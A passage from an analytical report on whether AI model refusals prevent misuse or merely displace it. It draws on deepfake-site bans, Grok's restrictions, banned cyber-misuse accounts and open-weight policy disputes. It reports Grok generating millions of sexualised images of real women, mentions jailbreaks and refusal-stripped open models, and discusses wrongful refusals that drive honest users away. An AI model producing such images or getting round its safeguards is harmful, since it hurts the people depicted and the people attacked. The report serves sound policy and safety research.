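But a community can grow after it moves. Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, and a week later somebody launched MrDeepfakes, which became one of the largest sites for fake pornography of real people. A researcher who measured activity a month after the ban could reasonably have concluded that the ban had worked.

How long the demand lasts seems to explain much of the difference between these cases. A suicidal crisis often passes, whereas opioid dependence persists from day to day. Displacement also requires an available substitute, as heroin was in the places where deaths rose fastest. The Reddit communities lost a large existing audience, which was hard to replace.

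By these standards, a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate tonight may well give up or cool off, but someone who makes a living from fraud has a reason to look for another model every day until he finds one that will help.

### The Civitai ban

Image models are better suited than chatbots to natural experiments because people share the models on public sites, where researchers can count them. In a natural experiment, researchers compare what happened before and after an outside event changed what people could do.

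Civitai is one of those sites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Civitai banned such models in May 2025. It attributed the decision partly to new laws, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also traces it to pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that users copied over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

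About a tenth of the models had therefore reappeared by then, but the share of misuse that was displaced could be higher or lower. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, that tenth could satisfy most of the demand. But the copies were hard to find, because they had names such as "Test model" and users needed a separate website to learn which person each one depicted. Members of the archivists' Discord group could do this easily, but someone who had found Civitai through a search engine probably couldn't.

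Civitai also gave notice, allowing the people who had uploaded the models "a short period of time" before it removed them, which left time to make copies.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found the same reaction to an earlier change. They identified 23,947 image models tailored to purposes that the main sharing sites prohibit or restrict. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day many of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site that lists models and links to copies of them. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai itself fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

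The first rule change evidently prompted people to make backups but didn't discourage them from uploading to Civitai. A drop of five models is too small to use for estimating a displacement share.

Wang and colleagues also report that 11.99 percent of the models had been banned by their original hosts and remained available through CivArchive. Estimating how often models remain available after a ban would also require knowing how many disappeared completely. The collection is also broader than its subject suggests, since only 935 models specialise in the likenesses of real people, and almost 38 percent infringe copyright or similar rights, for instance by drawing famous cartoon characters.

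### A new law and a closed website

The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. MrDeepfakes, a deepfake pornography site, shut down a week later after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened next on 4chan and two other sites it doesn't name.

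The study used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, it combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a mixture that had followed a similar path before the two events. The mixture's path after the events served as a forecast of how the deepfake section would have developed without them.

| Section | Posts per week compared with the forecast | New contributors per week compared with the forecast |
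|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown |
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | No reliable forecast |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | No reliable forecast |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked whether chance could explain the gaps by repeating the calculation for the ordinary sections, as if the events had affected them. The first three sections in the table diverged from their forecasts more than any ordinary section did, while the last two did not stand out. The test was weak for 4chan because there were only ten sections to rank.

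Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved to other sites instead of falling. But MrDeepfakes' former users can't account for most of the increase on those sites unless it had become far busier towards the end. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of around 130 a week over its seven years. Site A alone gained more than five times that many a week.

Better AI probably accounts for some of the increase. The ordinary sections were a fair guide to how much traffic each site would get, but not to the effect of new image and video models, which did little for those sections. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found that one family of open models, Wan, had produced two thirds of the AI videos posted to the same 4chan board in early 2026. The increase on site A had also begun by mid-March, before the House voted. Cuevas and Horta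 Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or were reacting to new British rules, and both explanations remain possible.

The study is better evidence against diffusion of benefits. If the law had frightened people who post deepfakes, activity should have fallen on other sites, and there is no clear sign that it did. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three sites was removing material, so they observed the effect of a law that nobody was yet enforcing there.

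### Grok's restrictions

The case most similar to a chatbot refusal is Grok, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. By its conservative estimate, at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

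X restricted image requests to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it said its Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. In the samples compared in AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half before the restrictions to less than 10 percent on 13 and 14 January.

Users who still wanted such images could turn to Grok's own app and website, which AI Forensics found would produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X, including full nudity. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters later tried dozens of prompts and Grok still complied with some. It did so even when the reporters said that the people pictured had not consented, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces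 sexualized images*. Months afterwards, WIRED found explicit fakes of famous women among the public creations on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Other leading sites would have had to increase their combined output about 85-fold to replace the images X stopped Grok from producing. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour from Grok's account in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* puts the combined figure for the other leading sites at 79 an hour.

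Displacement may be more likely than that comparison suggests, because much of the activity on other services may be private. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading websites for undressing people in photos had over 10 million visits in October 2025, or more than 13,000 an hour. These sites could plausibly have taken in many of Grok's users. Comparing their traffic before and after X's restrictions would help test this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

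The number of images grew fourteenfold within days, which is a better reason to think that the restrictions prevented a good deal of misuse. Presumably many of the people making them had not been making such images elsewhere in December, and joined in because it was free, took one short message and seemed to be what everyone was doing. Once X made it harder and most others had stopped, they had little reason to look for a specialist website.

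### How good the substitute is for each kind of harm

The third premise of the displacement argument is that other routes give help of comparable use. This is close to true for routine fraud text, which small open-weight models write well enough. A fake bank email only has to convince its victim, and better writing from Claude would add little, so the usefulness weight must be close to 1. Writing is also rarely the hardest part of the crime. A fraudster needs a list of addresses and a way to collect the money, and he could reuse an old email if every model refused. Refusals should therefore prevent a smaller share of this fraud than of almost any other misuse. They may matter more to an operation like the network of dating personas, whose operators needed millions of consistent replies and would have had to pay for another model to write them.

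Someone who is refused sexual images by one model can switch to another that may be better at making them. Cui and colleagues attribute more than 40 percent of the AI images in their 4chan collection to the open Stable Diffusion family. Wang and colleagues tested 170 specialised models on prompts that matched their purpose, and an AI judge rated the harmfulness of the results at 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for the general models they were built from. People who can't run a model can ask someone else to make the images. A small group on 4chan does this for strangers, and one of its members posted 780 images.

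If the harm is measured by how explicit the picture is, the weight could therefore exceed 1. But ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) finds that many abusers also want to humiliate the target in public. Grok answered requests in public on X, in some cases underneath the woman's own photo. An open model is worse for public humiliation, even if its pictures are more explicit, because the abuser has to upload the picture from his own account and find an audience.

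In cyberattacks, how much a weaker model hinders the attacker depends on the target. An uncensored model was enough for the Spanish-speaking hacker in Cisco Talos's logs, whose targets had elementary flaws. An attacker who scans thousands of poorly maintained sites can also make up for a model that succeeds half as often by trying twice as many sites. This works badly against a single well-defended company, since each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software is harder still, and the lag between closed and open-weight models matters most for that task.

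A weaker model probably loses the most usefulness in work on biological and chemical weapons, because long projects magnify small differences in reliability. In a hypothetical project with 20 steps, where every step must be right and nobody can check a step until the end, a model whose advice is right 99 percent of the time would get through all 20 steps in about 82 percent of cases. A model whose advice is right 90 percent of the time would do so in about 12 percent, so it would be about a seventh as useful for the whole project despite looking nearly as good on single questions.

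Real projects are more complicated than this, and an expert would catch some of the mistakes, but the calculation may help explain why the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report got mainly clerical help from weak models. Mistakes are easier to notice in software because a program that doesn't work usually fails when its author runs it.

A displacement share is of little use for weapons of this kind because very few tasks are completed, possibly none, and a single success could do more harm than all scam emails combined. If a refusal moves ten people to a weaker model and one of them succeeds there, the low average weight understates the harm.

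### The case for near-full displacement

Most refused users could give up even if nearly all misuse moved elsewhere. Suppose 100 casual misusers each attempt one harmful task a month, and ten professionals each complete 50. The provider refuses them all. Every casual misuser loses interest, and every professional switches to an open-weight model. About 91 percent of the people have stopped, but 500 of the 600 tasks still happen, so the displacement share is 0.83.

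The chat logs that Kireyev studied aren't enough to determine how much misuse is displaced and how much is prevented, because they mostly show what ordinary users do. Professional misusers have lasting demand, like the users of OxyContin, and much of what they want is routine work that a weaker model does well. Some of them also supply others, so one person who adapts can restore access for hundreds.

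The trade in fake nudes has so far recovered from most attempts to shrink it. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025) announced the closures in June 2025. Indicator found that traffic to ten leading sites was 4 percent higher in October than six months before, and that traffic to the best known, Clothoff, was more than double its earlier monthly average. CIR's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* explains that operators often keep their audience, payments and image generation outside the bot, so they lose little when Telegram removes it.

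The argument lacks a measurement of how concentrated misuse is. If the ten professionals completed five tasks each instead of 50, the same behaviour would displace 50 of 150 tasks, or one third. No provider appears to have published the distribution of harmful tasks across its users. The evidence from fake nudes also concerns a market whose products were open from the start, so it may not generalise well to abilities that only closed models have.

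### The case for large prevention

One argument that refusals prevent a lot of misuse starts from the British gas case, in which most of the people affected did not turn to other lethal methods, though these remained available. Many misusers may likewise depend on impulse and easy opportunity, as most of Grok's users in January seem to have done. Preventing casual misuse may also reduce professional misuse later, because some of today's professionals presumably began as amateurs who found the first attempt easy.

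Delay also prevents some attacks, even when the misuse eventually moves to other models. Suppose a new closed model could find flaws that would allow 100 serious attacks, and defenders with access to the same model fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. Only 12 or 13 of the attacks would still be possible if open-weight models took nine months to catch up, compared with 50 if they took three. Each new generation of closed models reveals new flaws and gives defenders another head start, so the lag can keep preventing attacks year after year even if it never grows.

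Delay helps less against fraud, because defenders can't use the time to fix people's susceptibility to scams the way they can patch software. Holding back 40 scams a month for nine months still prevents 360 scams, unless the fraudsters run extra scams afterwards to catch up. After the nine months, though, scams resume at the old rate.

The benefit also depends on who can use the model during the delay, since refusals can hinder defenders too, as they did at Hugging Face. If filters slow defenders so much that they need nine months to fix half of the flaws, 50 of the 100 attacks are still possible when the open-weight model arrives after nine months. The same number would be possible if the model had arrived after three months and refusals had not hindered defenders.

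## Measuring harm across providers and weakening the loop

Whether refusals displace nearly all misuse or prevent much of it depends on what people do after a refusal, and a provider can't observe them once they leave. Several kinds of measurement could follow them further, but each misses some people, though not always the same ones.

### Counting by task

A provider could start by regrouping the requests it already stores. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse spread over separate conversations, shows one way to do it. Experts list the components an attack needs, and the system keeps a tally of how many each user has collected. A login form in one conversation and code for sending email in another both look innocent, but add two components to the tally. *Magnet* compares three detectors on 336 scenarios, which combine real ChatGPT conversations with generated attacks.

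Such a tally would show whether a refused user went on to collect the task's remaining components on the same platform. It would overcount, because web developers also need login forms and email code for legitimate work, and it would miss any component obtained from another company. *Magnet* tests detection on prepared scenarios and does not report how many harmful tasks people complete.

### The 832 banned accounts

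Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts accounts instead of requests. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for what the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact.

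Nobody outside Anthropic could have produced this much detail. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832, and this technique predicted high risk better than any other. The number of techniques an account used was a poor predictor. One espionage group scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to detect the behaviour associated with high scores.

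The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work, though they say better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Departures could produce the same increase. Of every 100 accounts in the first half, 67 were low-risk. If 41 of those 67 had given up or moved to another model while the other 33 accounts stayed, 33 of the remaining 59 (56 percent) would be medium-risk or higher, even though nobody had become more dangerous. The study doesn't show that this happened, but it can't rule it out because it has no data on people who left before a ban.

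The way Guru and colleagues chose the accounts makes this worse. They picked 832 of the accounts Anthropic had banned for this kind of misuse because these had left enough detail to map. Someone who met a refusal on the first day and never came back would be unlikely to qualify. The sample leans towards people who stayed a long time and probably got something useful, so it can't show how often refusals work. It is also weak support for the study's claim that the number of such attackers is growing.

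The study does give an idea of what a provider loses when misusers leave. The median account used 16 techniques. If its owner had been refused on the second technique and switched to an uncensored model at home, Anthropic would have seen only two and might never have investigated. It would have had less data to train its classifiers on and to share with its partners, even if the weaker model made the attacks less effective.

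### Comparing companies that change at different times

Two companies rarely tighten their safeguards in the same week, and researchers could use the time between the changes. In a hypothetical case, company A tightens first, company B does so some months later, and company C changes nothing.

| Harmful tasks completed per month | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 2,300 |
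| After A tightens | 600 | 900 | 560 | 2,060 |
| After B tightens too | 640 | 500 | 620 | 1,760 |

When A tightens, it loses 400 tasks and the other two gain 160, a displacement share of 0.40. When B tightens, it loses 400 and the others gain 100, a share of 0.25. A general rise in misuse might coincide with one of these changes but is less likely to coincide with both.

It is a mistake to treat a rival as an unaffected comparison, because B's figures include people who had just left A. Comparing A's fall of 400 tasks with B's rise of 100 would give 400 + 100 = 500 tasks. The method also misses models running on home computers, so the true shares could be higher. The companies would also need to define a harmful task in the same way and share their counts with someone.

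Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used similar reasoning in their study of deepfake sites. Chatbot users faced an unusually abrupt change in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The Next Web reports that the company had no practical way to apply a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. Traffic at other providers in the following days would show where people go when a model disappears, but nearly all of the movement would come from honest customers because everyone lost access.

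### Watching people, downloads and losses

A panel of volunteers who let researchers record their use of every chatbot would fill the largest gap in the log-based evidence. Logs don't show whether a user who left lost interest or opened a rival's app. The MonitrLLM pilot studied everyday chatbot use, but not refusals in particular. A panel for studying misuse would have to be enormous, because if one user in 1,000 attempts a harmful task in a given month, a panel of 5,000 would contain about five of them, and fraudsters are unlikely to volunteer. Panels are much better suited to studying honest users. They could show how many doctors and security engineers leave after a wrongful refusal, and whether they come back once the provider fixes it.

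Researchers have published many forum and download counts. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against removing refusals from open-weight models, cites an audit of more than 8,600 altered models with tens of millions of tracked downloads. These totals are weak evidence about misuse, but the timing of downloads might be more informative. If downloads doubled in the week after a large provider tightened its safeguards and then stayed high, displacement would be a reasonable guess, unless a popular new model or installation tool had appeared in the same week. Even then, nobody would know what the downloaders did with the models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the real-world spread, use and impact of these models as hard to track.

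Counts of harm avoid this problem because a stolen pension is a loss whichever model wrote the email. They also include harm done by people who went back to working without AI, whom the displacement share leaves out. Governments already publish totals for reported fraud, but one company's safeguards would have only a tiny effect on them. Suppose fraud costs a country $10 billion a year, AI helps with a fifth of it, one provider's models account for a quarter of that fifth, and new safeguards prevent a tenth of the fraud involving that provider's models. The saving is $50 million, or half a percent of the total, and ordinary year-to-year variation would easily hide it.

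Incident reports are more specific but less consistent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of an incident makes serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, so their numbers won't be comparable. The Forum is an industry body whose members would have to file such reports, so it has an interest in narrow definitions, but its point about comparability seems right. A rise in reports may also mean only that more people have started reporting.

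These measurements would supply some of the feedback that the STPA analysis found missing. Meanwhile, providers and governments can try to weaken the loop.

### Giving fewer people a reason to leave

A provider can close the gap that drives the loop for honest users by answering them. Anthropic now uses its Cyber Verification Program to handle riskier cybersecurity work that both attackers and defenders do, which lets defenders continue that work. Programmes like this are a sensible answer to cases like Hugging Face's change of model.

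Legitimate users who leave probably have little direct effect on misuse, since a security engineer who switches to an open-weight model does no harm there. Their indirect effect could matter more, because frustrated professionals and hobbyists are part of the audience for jailbreaks and uncensored models, and some of them write tools that criminals later use. Guru and colleagues describe the programme but don't report how many defenders use it or how many had been leaving, so we can only guess at its effect on departures.

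The drawbacks are easier to see. A provider has to vet people, applicants give up some privacy, and approved accounts are worth stealing. In biology, the provider may also have to deliberately refuse honest people. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance. The company has therefore restricted a wide range of work that could serve both medicine and weapons.

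The main objection to identity checks is that they don't reveal a person's purpose. The researchers whom Anthropic blocked from biological work might well have had the right qualifications. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, although it also said they had disguised the purpose of their research. Identity checks work best with a second check, such as proof that a tester has the system owner's permission.

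### Sharing warnings between companies

Someone who takes a jailbreak to another company's chatbot gains less if that company already knows about it. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted a channel for sharing such information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), under a March 2025 agreement. The channel covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this has supported their safety work, but it gives no numbers. Anthropic (2026) also says it shares intelligence from its misuse cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

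In Commey's model, if three companies together close three of four equally good routes, a person's rate of finding a substitute falls by three quarters and the average wait becomes four times as long. That helps, but the fourth route might be an open-weight model, where warning the developer helps less because a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. The security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak the open-weight Kimi 2.6, told its developer, Moonshot, and had received no reply when CBS News reported the case.

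The agreement also provides the least coverage where displacement is probably greatest. For example, a banned romance scammer doesn't fit any of its categories well unless he used a new jailbreak. The Forum argues that the limited scope keeps the shared information useful, which is plausible, but it also means the channel mainly covers biology and cyberattacks. Government plans have a different gap. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the information-sharing centre proposed in the US AI Action Plan would serve infrastructure sectors that use AI, not the companies that build the most advanced models.

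Legal worries also limit sharing. The Forum says companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that coordination among the large labs might count as restricting output under American competition law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested an exemption, but Lehane thought none was needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them preserve their lead.

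Gomez's complaint applies much more to shared industry rules than to passing on a jailbreak. A shared list of banned people would be harder to defend, because a biologist whom one company flagged by mistake would lose access to every major model at once and would have a strong reason to download an open one.

### Making the substitutes weaker

In October 2026, Moonshot provided a rare test of a safeguard built into an open-weight model. It removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to publish by 4 November. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If an attack needed five such successes in a row, each independent of the others, its chance of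 working would fall from about 61 to 35 percent.

Nobody has independently verified these scores. Even with the precaution, the model did better than its predecessor, so an attacker who switches to it gets more help than the previous Kimi would have given, though less than Moonshot could have supplied.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that November, cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of a model's initial training data can prevent misuse more robustly, but it calls the available techniques immature. The usual objection is that people with the right data can train the missing skill back in. Filtering also takes the skill away from defenders, and Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention. Poor safeguards also create risks beyond the open model itself. *International AI Safety Report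 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Hosting services could make altered models harder to find. According to *Decoy Direction Optimization*, guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, makes hosts and other distributors responsible for monitoring and mitigating misuse. The best evidence that removing models has an effect comes from the Civitai ban, after which users copied only about a tenth of the deleted models to Hugging Face. But a host would have to review thousands of uploads, some of which safety researchers need, and people who already have the files can upload them elsewhere.

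Release standards would apply earlier, before a model's weights are public. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users. At present each developer sets its own standards. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss, tested a version it had trained to do harm, and released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without reporting comparable tests.

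Özcan and colleagues rightly worry that OpenAI's standard is a moving target. If each developer may release anything only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, every release raises the limit for the next one. Each decision looks harmless under the displacement argument, because a misuser could get nearly the same help elsewhere, but the substitutes available to misusers steadily improve.

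### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese model in the same series, came close enough to the best American models in July 2026 to start a political argument about whether to restrict open weights. On 24 July a coalition published a letter asking policymakers not to restrict them. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition. Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed the letter, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it.

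Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a released model and altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that many independent teams will find more flaws in an open model than one company would.

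Anthropic didn't sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that the company wanted to shield its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would have to be global to work.

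Experts still disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, citing biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population against it would take years. The letter's argument comes from software, where a defender can fix a flaw as soon as somebody finds it, and Hugging Face's experience supports it there. Neither argument transfers well to the other field, so a single rule for all open-weight models would probably be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

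Other critics think Anthropic's position is inconsistent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells to the American government and military, so its warnings about China concern which state has the capability rather than safety. The Next Web recalls that when the June order affected Anthropic's own models, the company protested that the same capability was widely available in other models. A month later, the letter's signatories made a similar argument, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules.

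That argument is sound for scam emails, because restricting future releases would not recall the models that already write them well. A restriction could still lengthen the delay before misusers get the newest abilities, but it would achieve little unless it bound Chinese developers. China has proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, though the draft is still open for comment.

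### Protecting the targets

A patched server resists an attack whether the attacker used Claude, DeepSeek or no model at all. If 1,000 harmful tasks a month depend on one provider and 3,000 on others, a defence that stops a tenth of all the tasks prevents 400. To match that, the provider would have to stop 40 percent of the tasks on its own platform without any of them being carried out elsewhere.

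This approach has broad support, but so far mostly in words. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). The letter asks governments to share intelligence and provide funding, and AI developers to offer defenders access, money and training. It proposes no specific sums, according to *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (The Korea Times, 2026). In biology, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would catch a dangerous order regardless of which model helped design it.

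Protection is expensive because thousands of organisations have to pay for it, and those with the weakest defences are often the least able to afford it. The owner of the Telegram application that let anyone log in without a password probably had not read open letters about cyber defence.

Offenders can also change targets. A bank that holds suspicious transfers for a day protects its own customers, but the fraudster can call another bank's customers instead. Rules that apply to every bank would leave him fewer alternative targets, but some victims have no comparable defense. A woman whose photographs are already online can't protect them from an image model, so she still depends heavily on safeguards on the models and on the removal of fakes after they appear.
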